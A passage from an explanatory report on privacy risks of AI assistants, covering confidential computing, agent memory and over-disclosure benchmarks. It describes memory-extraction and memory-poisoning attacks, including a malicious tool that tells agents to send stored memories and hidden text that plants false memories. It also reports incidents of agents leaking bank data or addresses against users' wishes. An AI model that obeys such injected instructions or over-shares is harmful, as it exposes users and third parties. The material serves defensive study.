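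An agent can also have different terms from the chatbot sold under the same brand. In January 2025, OpenAI kept deleted chats, browsing history and screenshots from Operator, an early web-browsing agent, for up to 90 days. The limit for ChatGPT was 30 days, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s Operator saves deleted data months longer than ChatGPT* (2025). For its Atlas browser, OpenAI deletes web pages as soon as it has summarised them and deletes the summaries within seven days. A reviewer assessing dots should check its terms rather than assume that ChatGPT's apply.

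### Keeping the data on the device

These terms are all promises. The most direct technical alternative is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer, so the provider receives nothing. A local model could search Ruth's mail for Priya's free days without copying Tom's message anywhere.

The drawback is that on-device models are less capable, because a phone has far less memory and computing power than a data centre. Small models struggle most with long tasks that need many tool calls. An on-device assistant also stops when the battery dies, whereas Muse and dots keep working. Companies that use local models tend to send harder requests to a server, so the privacy of the whole system also depends on which requests go there and how that server works.

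### Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024, to give a server some of the privacy of a phone. When a request is too demanding for the device, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The phone asks for proof of which software the available servers are running. Each server's hardware signs a measurement, a short code computed from the software that changes if anyone alters the software.
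2. The phone compares the measurement with a public log of the versions Apple has released, which outside researchers can inspect.
3. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. An outside company relays it, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
4. The server runs the model, returns the answer and discards the data. Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a running machine.

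The first two steps, called remote attestation, let the phone refuse a server whose software Apple has secretly changed. They can't show that the published software is free of mistakes, so the guarantee still depends on somebody examining it.

In June 2026, Apple announced that a new Siri would use Google's Gemini models and extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's hardware. The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing on his blog Cryptography Engineering, found the details vague but thought the system was probably good enough to keep both companies from accessing users' data.

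### Confidential computing

Google's part of that system uses confidential computing, a more general form of the same idea. Companies have long encrypted data in storage and in transit, but a running program's data is normally unencrypted in memory, where the machine's operator can access it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains the remedy, a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated part of a machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that no software can read. As with Apple's servers, a user's device can require attestation before sending anything.

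The encryption that Meta has promised for Muse by the end of 2026 would use protected hardware and a key that only the user holds. An agent that works while the user sleeps needs readable data, so the hardware would presumably have to hold the key or the decrypted data during that time. The user would then be relying on the hardware as well as on her key.

Meta has built such a system for WhatsApp, where AI features can summarise encrypted messages. Trail of Bits audited its security before launch and found several flaws that broke the feature's privacy guarantees, which Meta fixed (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The auditors warn that any input left out of the measurement can become a weakness, because someone could change it without changing the attestation.

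Physical access is a further problem. TEE.fail (October 2025) showed that a device costing under $1,000 could read secrets from trusted execution environments made by Intel and AMD. The device has to be attached to the server's memory, so a remote hacker couldn't use it, but the honest-but-curious party in this threat model may own the building and have physical access to the server.

In Anthropic's description of confidential inference, a key server decides which software can receive decryption keys, and it releases them only to a machine that has proved its state. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other organisations check the code and run their own key servers. That would be a considerable improvement, because when a provider controls both the software and the list of approved software, users have only its promise not to approve software that protects privacy less.

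### Green's argument

Green argues that even if private inference, which means running a model where its operator can't see the data, works perfectly, it protects the user only as long as the assistant does nothing except think. He compares it to locking an assistant in a windowless room with the user's files, where the files are safe but the assistant can't do much.

His example is a business dinner for six. The agent reads the user's messages to learn when everyone is free and that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Sichuan pepper. The same messages reveal that Mike is having an affair. To find a restaurant, the agent has to query a search engine or a more powerful public model, and the efficient way is to send a long list of facts about the guests. The data then leaves the protected server because the agent sends it, not because anyone has broken in, so its privacy depends on the agent's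 discretion.

Green identifies three parties who could benefit:

- **The search operator.** It learns what users want, based partly on conversations it could never have read directly. If the same company designs the agent, it also decides how much the agent puts in a query.
- **Strangers.** Anyone who can get text in front of the agent can try to trick it into sending data out.
- **Governments.** An agent that reads everything could report crimes, and the UK already has powers to demand that companies change their systems.

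He writes that cryptography aims to replace "I promise not to look" with "I can't". It offers no such guarantee when an agent's own instructions tell it to upload the data.

Green offers a scenario and no measurements, but there is good evidence for the mechanism. In the *MosaicLeaks* experiments described earlier, private facts leaked through sequences of search queries. OpenAI's page on connected apps confirms that information in a conversation may help formulate a web search, though some connected sources restrict this.

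A commenter on Green's post objected that Siri's agents have no access to the public internet and instead use an index of web knowledge that Apple maintains. The commenter gave no sources and wasn't sure how such an agent could book a table. If the description is right, Apple has avoided the search leak by making the agents less useful, which is the trade-off Green describes.

He may underestimate what attestation can contribute. If the attested software included a strict filter on outgoing queries, researchers could inspect the filter and the phone could verify that it was running. This would prevent a company from quietly loosening the rules, though it wouldn't guarantee good judgement about Mike's affair.

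### What encrypted traffic reveals

An internet provider or a café's Wi-Fi operator can't read encrypted packets but can see their size and timing, and may learn something from them. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this reveals about people who use agents.

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they do different kinds of work. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the results and another for the summary. Image generation produces a short description, then a pause, then a large transfer. Researchers wrote prompts that made each of 50 specialised agents use its main functions, and recorded the traffic. They divided each recording into short time slices, measured the number of packets and the volume of data in each, and trained a neural network on these measurements.

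The network classified activity into five kinds with 94.1% accuracy. It identified the agent with 86.7% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 penalises both false and missed identifications). When the test included agents that were not in its training data, the median score stayed above 0.80.

The researchers then tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used, reasoning that a doctor and a programmer need different tools. They sorted occupations into 12 categories and counted an attempt as successful if the correct category was among the top three guesses.

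| Users | Number | Right category in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, in occupations with more use for language models | 3,306 | 73.9% |
| Simulated, in all 923 occupations | 5,538 | 58.9% |
| Real people | 49 | 69.1% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time if the categories were equally common, so the traffic clearly carries information. The result for real people is the least certain because it is based on a small group and on which agents they preferred to use. The recordings were also unusually clear because the prompts were designed to bring out each agent's typical behaviour.

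The study applies only partly to Muse and dots, because someone who uses one general assistant for everything doesn't reveal her profession by her choice of agent. The activity results are more relevant, but much of such an assistant's work consists of exchanges between the provider's computers and other companies' computers, which someone monitoring a café's Wi-Fi can't observe.

Providers can hide these patterns by adding dummy packets, sending data in batches or evening out the flow, though this adds delay and uses more bandwidth. After Microsoft researchers showed in November 2025 that encrypted traffic could reveal a chatbot conversation's topic, Microsoft and OpenAI began adding random amounts of text to streamed replies, a first step that adds little overhead. The extra text disguises the size of each packet but not the long pauses during a tool call.

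### Signal's objection to agents in the operating system

Apple, Google and Microsoft, unlike Meta and OpenAI, make the operating systems on which other companies' apps run. Signal objects to their building agents into those systems. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, argued at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025 that an agent would need the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages to book concert tickets and tell friends about them. She said it would need nearly full control of the device and would almost certainly send data to a cloud server for processing. Reuters later showed with Muse that Signal's encryption doesn't protect messages from an agent on the recipient's device.

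In May 2025, Signal changed its Windows app to block all screenshots by default because of Recall, Microsoft's screenshot feature. It used a setting meant for copyrighted video, and complained that Microsoft had given developers no proper way to exclude their apps from Recall. The workaround can interfere with the screen readers that blind people use, so Signal had to make its app less accessible to protect its users' messages.

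Microsoft responded that Recall is optional, stores its screenshots encrypted on the user's own computer and does not send them to Microsoft. Users can also exclude apps. These measures address the risk of Microsoft seeing the screenshots, but they leave the choice to the computer's owner, so someone who sends that person a disappearing message has no say in whether Recall captures it.

An operating system already has technical access to every message it displays, so defenders of built-in agents can also argue that users trust its maker anyway. But the system can display a message without interpreting it, remembering it or acting on it. An agent that does these things exposes the message to the strangers and search operators in Green's argument, whom the user never chose to trust.

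It is better to restrict what the agent can reach. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing Windows agents that run under their own accounts, separate from the user's. Apple lets developers keep some control by declaring particular actions that Siri may perform in their apps. A messaging app could offer "send a message" without giving Siri access to the whole message history.

WhatsApp shows that senders could also have some control over whether AI processes their messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that people be able to keep their most sensitive chats out of WhatsApp's AI features, through a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. Signal is asking operating system makers to give apps a comparable right. WhatsApp can enforce its setting only within its own app, so a separate agent with access to the recipient's screen could still read the chat.

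## What the assistant remembers

A language model on its own keeps nothing between sessions, as AEPD points out. An assistant can use information it learned months earlier only because the software around the model saves that information and adds it to the model's input when it seems useful.

### How memory works

Remembering starts with choosing what to keep, and *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs for this. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model calls a memory tool to save something. In other systems, such as Mem0, a memory service for developers, a separate program monitors the conversation and picks out what to save. The user makes only some of these choices. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details a user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from information it can draw from past chats.

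A model usually condenses this material into short notes. AEPD sorts long-term memory into facts, past events and rules for doing tasks. After arranging Ruth's lunch with Priya, the assistant might store the fact that Ruth likes quiet restaurants, a record that it booked a table for Wednesday, and a rule that agendas go out with the invitation.

Many systems index the notes with embeddings so that they can find them again. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for each new request and gives the model the few notes whose embeddings are closest. Other systems have a second model select the relevant notes, or show the main model every saved note, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does.

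Retrieval can also happen in the middle of a task. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) describes agents that search their memory at every step of the loop, using the latest tool response as the query. A reply from a booking service can therefore determine which of Ruth's memories the model receives next.

### The appointment six weeks later

While planning the lunch, Ruth's assistant noticed her cardiology appointment on Thursday and chose Wednesday. Suppose it then saved this note: "Chose Wednesday for lunch with Priya. Ruth has cardiology at St Anne's on Thursdays." The note records a single appointment as a weekly one.

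Six weeks later, Ruth tells the assistant to move Thursday's site visit with Priya to Friday. She gives no reason. The request mentions Priya, a Thursday and a change of day, so it closely matches the old note. To explain the change politely, the model writes to Priya that Ruth has her cardiology appointment on Thursdays. Priya learns about a medical matter that Ruth never mentioned to her, and the explanation is also false, because Ruth has no appointment that week.

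Restricting the calendar connector to busy times after the lunch wouldn't have helped Ruth, because the assistant no longer needed the calendar to know about the appointment.

### Reuse in the wrong setting

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) measured how often models make this kind of mistake. It used profiles of ten fictional people, each with about 147 attributes covering matters such as health, money, housing and relationships. It paired each profile with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. For each task, the model received all of the person's memories and wrote one message to the recipient.

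The same attribute could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. GPT-5 labelled the attributes while simulating three attitudes to privacy, from very protective to unconcerned, and the researchers kept only the labels that were the same under all three. A typical task had about seven attributes that were necessary to include in the message and 84 that were inappropriate.

| Model | Private attributes revealed at least once | Necessary attributes shared |
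|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The middle column does not give the share of messages that leaked. Each model wrote five drafts for every task, and an attribute counted as revealed if it appeared in even one draft for one task where it didn't belong. This is a severe measure, but it suits memory, because a secret needs to escape only once. If a model reveals an attribute with probability $p$ in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ independent messages is

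$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each message has a 2% chance of leaking an attribute, the attribute has a 55% chance of leaking within 40 messages. The share of attributes that GPT-5 leaked in testing grew in a similar way, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, with one draft per task.

The leaked details were often oddly specific. One message to a university's financial aid office included the date the writer's blood pressure medication dose had increased, and another to an employer's benefits coordinator included a divorce case number. Models were better at choosing a relevant subject than at choosing which details of it to share. When GPT-5 wrote to the financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial facts but also 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld.

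Instructions to protect privacy made GPT-5 share less of everything, including what the recipient needed. Reasoning before answering worked better. The reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B revealed fewer private attributes than the non-reasoning version and shared almost as many necessary ones.

These figures could understate or overstate leakage. The judge counted an attribute only if the message stated its full value, so it would have missed a hint such as "Ruth will be at St Anne's until one". The models were also given every memory, and a system that retrieves only a few would probably leak less. GPT-5 may also have benefited from being tested on its own labels.

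All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that extra training in helpfulness can make a model start volunteering memories where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Even harmless memories can cause trouble in messages to other people. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models set aside a user's stored preferences when appropriate. For instance, if Ruth likes jokes in her assistant's replies, she probably doesn't want them in a letter to a planning authority.

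### Extraction by someone who queries the assistant

The leaks in *CIMemories* were accidental, but an attacker can also try to extract memories. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced an attack called MEXTRA, which targeted two agents built on GPT-4o. One searched patient records for clinicians, and the other shopped online. Each agent stored 200 past requests and retrieved examples from them when a new request arrived.

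The attacker used each agent as an ordinary customer would. In each prompt, the attacker claimed that the earlier examples were lost and asked for them in a form the agent normally produced. For example, the attacker told the shopping agent to type them into the shop's search box. With 30 prompts, the attack recovered 50 of the medical agent's stored requests and 26 of the shopping agent's.

A prompt could expose only the three or four records that the agent retrieved for it, so the retrieval method affected how much the attack recovered. The medical agent originally compared requests by their spelling. When the researchers had it compare meanings instead, the attack recovered 20 requests with one embedding model and 27 with another.

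MEXTRA works when several people share one memory. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 now tie each memory to a single user, so one user can't query another's. But Ruth's assistant still puts remembered facts into its tool calls, and the companies that run those tools receive them.

The SPORE attack uses a malicious tool that the user's agent has a reason to call. The tool's first response includes an instruction to pass along whatever the agent retrieves from memory. Later responses contain only a topic, such as health or money. The agent retrieves memories that match the topic and sends them to the tool in its next call. Agent software commonly stops after 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so the attack also leaves an instruction in memory that restarts the attack later.

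SPORE extracted 80% of stored records from agents built on GPT-5-mini when the researchers let it run without limit, and 47% when users' requests invoked the tool only 20 times. The 47% figure is more worrying because someone could easily use a weather or restaurant tool 20 times in a few months, while 80% is an upper bound for a tool that an agent calls constantly. If the tool also asks the user to log in, its operator can attach a name to the records.

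### Poisoning by planted content

Memory can also let an attack take effect long after it is planted. Pulipaka and colleagues studied documents containing hidden text, a form of prompt injection, that makes an assistant save a false memory about its user. One of their examples is a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. The user sees no effect when she opens the document, but weeks later the assistant may send her files to a stranger because its memory lists this as her preference.

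The researchers paired 700 ordinary documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories. Each memory was about either the user's preferences or beliefs, or an action the agent should take. They then ran new sessions without the document to see whether a planted memory came up and changed the agent's behaviour. The table shows results for assistants that save memories with their own tool.

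| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Acted on it in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The attackers had refined their wording through much trial and error. A cruder version, which put the false memory in a fake user review, succeeded with GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time for preferences and beliefs. The attack's success also depended on the topic of the later task. When a second model chose which memories to retrieve, it retrieved planted ones for at least 90% of related requests but at most 18% of unrelated ones.

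With every stage combined, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. Memories designed to send data out were among the harder ones to plant, so the risk to privacy is probably lower than these overall rates. The researchers also tried 25 attacks in the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked in each. This shows that the problem affects real products, but it doesn't measure how often, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

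An optimised warning in the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) reduced the rate of false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 1.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 6.2% with Kimi-K2.6. When the attackers adapted to the warning, the rates rose to 15.2% with GPT-5.5 and 64.6% with Kimi-K2.6. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini, so a provider can reduce the risk by changing the surrounding software, without training a new model.

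### Traits that nobody stated

An assistant infers some of what it remembers about a user from their messages. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a person and had them update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The pilot covered only two fictional people, and its instructions exaggerated the growth by encouraging models to keep earlier attributes. But the small GPT-5.4-nano went from 14.5 to 15 with the same instructions, so models don't inevitably accumulate attributes on this scale.

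Inferred traits may be wrong, and the user can't easily correct a guess she doesn't know about. Outsiders can also discover these traits, even if the assistant never states them. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses "user model" for any information a system assembles about a person to guide its decisions. It may be a readable profile or a set of numbers. Many developers consider storing a user model safer than keeping the original messages, because an attacker can't extract wording that is no longer stored.

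The researchers' attack, UMPeek, ignores the wording and examines the assistant's choices. The attacker is someone the assistant deals with on the user's behalf, such as a supplier, and sends only ordinary requests. The attack has four steps:

1. Make a request that leaves something open. If the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and the assistant recommends vegetarian places, the user may be vegetarian.
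2. Repeat the request to see whether the choice was a coincidence.
3. Change the task, for instance to ordering catering, and see whether the same guess predicts the result.
4. Keep only guesses that the evidence supports and no later choice contradicts.

Li and colleagues tested the UMPeek attack on nearly 49,000 cases, using four sets of personalised tasks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests per case. UMPeek had an F1 score of 0.619, while the best of seven rival attacks scored 0.100. Careful choice of questions accounted for much of UMPeek's advantage. On a smaller sample, it scored 0.651, but only 0.281 with a similar number of questions in a fixed order.

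The main experiment used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, so the tests on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0 are more relevant to current products. In those tests, UMPeek averaged 0.500 with only three requests, against 0.180 for the next best attack. The researchers used 20 facts per service and first confirmed that the service had retained each one, so the score measures how well an outsider can recover a remembered fact, not how much of a person's life is exposed. The facts were about fictional users and included interests such as travel photography. A medical condition might be easier or harder to detect.

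Checking each reply for private information did little to stop an attacker who kept asking questions. With one such check, UMPeek recovered about 65% as much after 16 follow-ups as it did with no defence, and with another it recovered 90% as much. A third defence compared each choice with the one the assistant would have made without personalisation, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It reduced the average score to 0.187 but made the assistant worse at its tasks. This conflict between privacy and usefulness is hard to avoid, because a useful personal choice must depend on something about the person.

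### Why deletion is hard

Suppose Ruth deletes the cardiology appointment from her calendar. The note about Thursdays remains, and so does its embedding, which an attacker may be able to use to reconstruct the text. The assistant may also have inferred that Ruth prefers not to meet on Thursdays. A search for "cardiology" would not find this preference, although it exists only because of the appointment. The provider's logs may contain all of these.

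To delete everything, the software would need a record of which items it derived from which sources. Even with such a record, a summary is difficult to correct. If a model condensed 40 emails into one paragraph and Tom asks for his email to be removed, the system has to rewrite the paragraph from the other 39. It can do this only if it still has them, so a provider that discards old emails to protect privacy may be unable to remove one person from a summary.

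In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that deletes or revokes data already written to an agent's memory or index. They consider it an open problem to make an agent forget something across its caches and derived copies. Researchers have techniques for removing data from a trained model but have yet to work out how to apply them to a running agent's memory.

Users do much of the deleting themselves. ChatGPT users have to delete chats, files and memories separately, and OpenAI also tells them to check connected apps, which are easy to overlook. If Ruth erases the note but leaves the appointment in a connected calendar, the assistant can retrieve the information again. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

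It is easier not to store the information in the first place. The AEPD recommends expiry dates, regular checks for outdated entries, and a way to turn off storage for sensitive parts of a task. It distinguishes turning storage off from telling the model to ignore what it has stored, which leaves the data in place and relies on the model following the instruction.

### Separate memories

A provider can also limit the damage by dividing memory into compartments. AEPD describes a range of designs, from a single store where the agent can retrieve anything to a separate memory for every purpose, case and user. If Ruth's assistant had a compartment for dealing with Priya, that compartment could hold Priya's office address and the project's history. The hospital appointment would be stored elsewhere, so the model could not mention it in an email about a site visit.

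Compartments would also help against the attacks. A malicious restaurant tool could extract only the memories available for booking restaurants, and a false memory planted during one project would not affect another. Neither protection would be complete, since planted memories do most of their harm in related tasks.

The financial aid example suggests that drawing the boundaries by subject isn't enough, because GPT-5 revealed the wrong financial facts along with the right ones. Drawing them by contact is more promising, but only if Priya's compartment contains what Ruth would share with Priya. Muse's pages about people are also organised by contact, but they are profiles and provide no barrier by themselves.

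Strict compartments make an assistant less useful because they keep it from connecting things. The assistant might book lunch during the cardiology appointment, or ask Ruth for the same address in three different projects. Notes can also lose their meaning when a system separates them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points to a *CIMemories* profile that gives the user's name once and afterwards calls him "he". A later note about his girlfriend, stored apart from the first, no longer shows whose girlfriend she is.

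Two recent proposals, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) and *Authorization Before Context* (2026), label each memory with the audience allowed to receive it. The second checks that label before the memory enters the model's context, so privacy depends less on the model's discretion. Someone still has to decide who belongs in each audience, and Ruth is unlikely to label hundreds of notes herself.

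For scheduling, a reasonable compromise is to share conclusions between compartments without the reasons behind them. The compartment for Priya could receive "Ruth is busy on Thursday from 11 to 1", set to expire on Thursday evening, and nothing about the hospital. This would prevent both the double booking and the email six weeks later. It works less well when the reason affects the task. If Ruth asked for help planning a month of lighter work after a heart operation, an assistant that had only her busy times could not help much.

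## Sharing the wrong information with no attacker involved

Ruth's assistant included an unnecessary sentence about her cardiology appointments in its email to Priya, though nobody had tricked it. Ruth had given it access to her calendar, Priya was the right person to write to, and the email succeeded in moving the site visit. This is over-disclosure, which means sharing more than the task needs, or sharing with someone who should not have the information, when nobody is attacking.

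Researchers have paid little attention to leaks by agents. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) analysed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for users' chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks by agents and two other topics: inferring people's traits and gathering scattered facts about them online. Several of the studies below appeared at the end of that period or after it, so the share of papers on leaks by agents has probably grown.

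### Content, recipient and detail

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to tell Priya that a medical appointment will make her late on Thursday. The message can go wrong in three ways:

- **Wrong content.** The email adds that Ruth is also talking to a recruiter that afternoon. Priya has no need for this fact in any form.
- **Wrong recipient.** The assistant replies to an old thread, and the message reaches everyone in Priya's department. It would have been fine if only Priya had received it.
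- **Too much detail.** The email says that Ruth has cardiology at St Anne's at 11.30. Ruth did want to mention an appointment, but "a medical appointment" was enough.

Excess detail is probably the easiest mistake to miss, because the subject is legitimate. A filter that treated all health information alike would either block the message Ruth asked for or let it through with the cardiology department named.

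People also send messages to the wrong recipient, and misdirected email has long been among the most common incidents in the ICO's data breach figures. But someone writing an email can see the address, whereas an assistant may choose the recipient while its user is asleep. Some of the chats Paul reported from Muse may have been misdirected in this way.

Some disclosures pass all three tests but still violate the conditions under which the information should be shared. For example, Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a real buyer before Robb had agreed to the sale.

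### The bank balances in Slack

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, connected his bank account to Grok Bot, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI offers as an "AI teammate". The bot then posted his bank balances in a Slack channel for his company's executives, under Mac's name. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the screenshots that Mac published. The message was a "monthly financial audit" that itemised his spending, including credit card payments and the septic tank drains for a gym he was building in a barn. When Mac confronted the bot, it replied "That's on me" and offered to delete the post if it was still up, although deleting it would not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read it.

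The audit might have been quite useful if the bot had sent it only to Mac. The mistake was therefore mainly in who received it, and a filter that checked for financial information but not who would receive it would have blocked the useful version too.

*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer, while *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (InternetUA, 2026) attributes it to a mix-up between chat names. Both could be true. A shared computer would explain how an agent that writes in Slack could reach the bank data, and similar names would explain why it picked that channel.

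The two causes need different remedies. Giving each agent its own computer would keep the bank data away from the agent that posts at work. If the problem was the channel's name, a confirmation listing the people who would receive the audit would have been more useful. A prompt that asked only whether the bot could "post the monthly audit" might not have helped, since Mac could have approved it thinking the message would be private.

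### Knowing a norm and following it

*PrivacyLens* (2024), by Yijia Shao and colleagues, gave researchers a way to measure over-disclosure by agents. In one of its cases, an assistant reads the calendar of a user called John, then drafts an email telling his manager that John is "talking to a few companies about switching jobs".

Shao and colleagues built each case in three stages:

1. They started with a norm about what people should not share, expressed through the parameters of contextual integrity. They took 493 of these from privacy regulations, earlier research and surveys of the public.
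2. They expanded the norm into a short story with named people and a reason for them to communicate.
3. They turned the story into a record of an agent at work in a simulated environment. The agent has already searched the user's email or calendar, and the model under test has to write the final message.

This design tested a model twice on the same norm. One test asked whether a particular disclosure was acceptable, and the other had the model write the message and checked whether the information appeared. Models usually recognised that the disclosure was unacceptable when asked, but often made it anyway when writing the message. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%.

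A plausible explanation for the gap is that asking whether John's assistant may tell his manager about job interviews singles out the one fact that matters. When a model writes the email, no one has asked it about privacy, and it has to notice that fact among everything its tools have returned while also trying to produce a complete and friendly reply.

Both models are now old, so those rates have little bearing on Muse or dots. The gap still matters because privacy quizzes, a common kind of test, measure whether a model can identify the norms but may reveal very little about whether its emails will follow them.

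PrivacyLens also can't detect some mistakes. The task specifies who receives the message, so a model can't post it in the wrong channel. The earlier tool calls are also fixed, so the benchmark can't count personal data that an agent might put into a search before writing the message.

### Letting the agent do the whole task

In later benchmarks, agents carry out more of the task themselves. *AgentDAM* (2025), from researchers at Meta, has 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. Each task comes with information about the user, only some of which the agent needs. For example, an agent asked to post a question on the forum might have notes that also mention the user's divorce. A language model checks what the agent typed at each step for sensitive information that the task did not require. The benchmark also records whether the agent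 finished the task, so an agent can't score well by doing nothing.

AgentDAM tests data minimisation, which means using sensitive information only when the task requires it. This is a stricter standard than whether a disclosure would offend anyone. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models often used sensitive information they did not need.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) surveys the benchmarks that followed. PrivacyLens-Live turned the fixed PrivacyLens cases into tasks with working tools and exchanges between agents, and its developers found considerably more leakage there than in the fixed version. SPILLage, a benchmark for web agents, also covers what they reveal through clicks, scrolling and navigation. If Ruth's assistant ordered snacks for a client meeting and ticked a shop's "heart-healthy" filter because of her appointment, the shop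 could learn something about her health even though no message mentioned it.

In Ngong and colleagues' tests of somewhat newer models, described earlier, the final output leaked private information in 24% to 40% of scenarios. PrivacyLens used different scenarios and scoring, so its similar results from two years before don't show that models have failed to improve. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since the newer tests.

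The researchers put an easily leaked secret in every case, so these rates are better for comparing models or remedies than for predicting how often an ordinary user's assistant will over-share.

### Privacy instructions

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the system prompt, such as a reminder to share only what the recipient needs. Shim and colleagues conclude from the PrivacyLens results that such prompts reduce but do not eliminate inappropriate disclosure. AgentDAM reports more success from also giving the model worked examples of deciding which data a task requires.

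*Muse Said He Was Home*, a post on the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, reports that after the keyboard sale Robb told Muse to stop sharing his address. He then had friends test it, and Muse gave out the address again. This was one man's informal test, but if the account is accurate, the failure is worse than most in the benchmarks. Robb had named a single fact that Muse was never to give out, so his instruction didn't need the interpretation that a general instruction to respect privacy does, and a few lines of ordinary software could have blocked the address.

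Instructions can also work too broadly and suppress facts the recipient needs, as happened with GPT-5 in the *CIMemories* tests.

### A separate check before sending

Since models answer questions about privacy better than they act on the answers, a developer can make the model answer those questions before it acts. *Privacy in Action* (2025) introduced PrivacyChecker, a method that does this. Before the agent sends anything, the model lists each flow of information in the proposed action, stating who is sending what, about whom, to whom and on what terms. It judges each flow separately, then writes the message using only information from the flows it has approved.

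For Ruth's email, the list would include "Ruth's calendar, to Priya, about Ruth, cardiology appointment". In this form, the disclosure looks much more like the direct questions that models answered well in PrivacyLens.

On the PrivacyLens cases, the method reduced the leak rate from 33% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 36% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The researchers reported that the messages remained as helpful as before. The reduction is large for a method that requires no new training, although it adds computing time to every message.

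The check can fail in at least two ways. If the model leaves a flow off its list, that flow is never checked. The model can also assess a flow correctly for one recipient and then send the message somewhere else, which may be what happened to Mac. The check should therefore use the channel's member list from Slack instead of the model's description of who is in the channel.

### Training on contextual norms

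A provider can also train a model to make better decisions without a separate step. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used about 700 invented tasks, each with some facts that belonged in the message and some that did not. The researchers had the model reason about which facts belonged before writing, then rewarded it for including those and penalised it for including the others.

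Training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure in models of several sizes while maintaining task performance. The trained models also leaked less on PrivacyLens, which they had not seen in training. This suggests that what they learned applies beyond the 700 training exercises.

Training needs to score both the facts an assistant should share and the facts it should withhold, because a model that lost points only for leaks would soon learn to write almost nothing. *Privacy Collapse* warns that later training in helpfulness can undo the privacy gains, so a provider needs to repeat its privacy tests after every update.

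Instructions, checks and training all rely on a language model to decide what to share. Shim and colleagues point out that this protection is probabilistic and depends on the model classifying a situation as risky.

### Whether users notice the leak in a draft

An assistant can also show the user a draft and let her decide. Most people seem to want this. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) surveyed 300 adults in the United States, and 63.7% preferred to review an agent's message before it was sent. The study then tested whether reviewing the message protected them.

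Each participant received one of six scenarios from PrivacyLens, with 50 people per scenario. In one, a friend named Emily asks for help with a job opportunity, and the user's data include another candidate's traumatic experience. Participants first wrote a reply without help. They then saw an agent's reply and chose whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both looked good. The researchers had selected cases in which the agent's reply contained every item that PrivacyLens labels as sensitive. They did not mention privacy until the participant had decided.

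Afterwards, they pointed out the sensitive items and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each one. This let them judge every participant by that person's own standard. For participant $n$, the leakage rate was

$$SLR_n=\frac{|SL_n|}{|H_n|},$$

where $H_n$ is the set of items the participant rated as harmful to disclose, and $SL_n$ contains those that appeared in the message. Someone who considered nothing harmful received a rate of zero.

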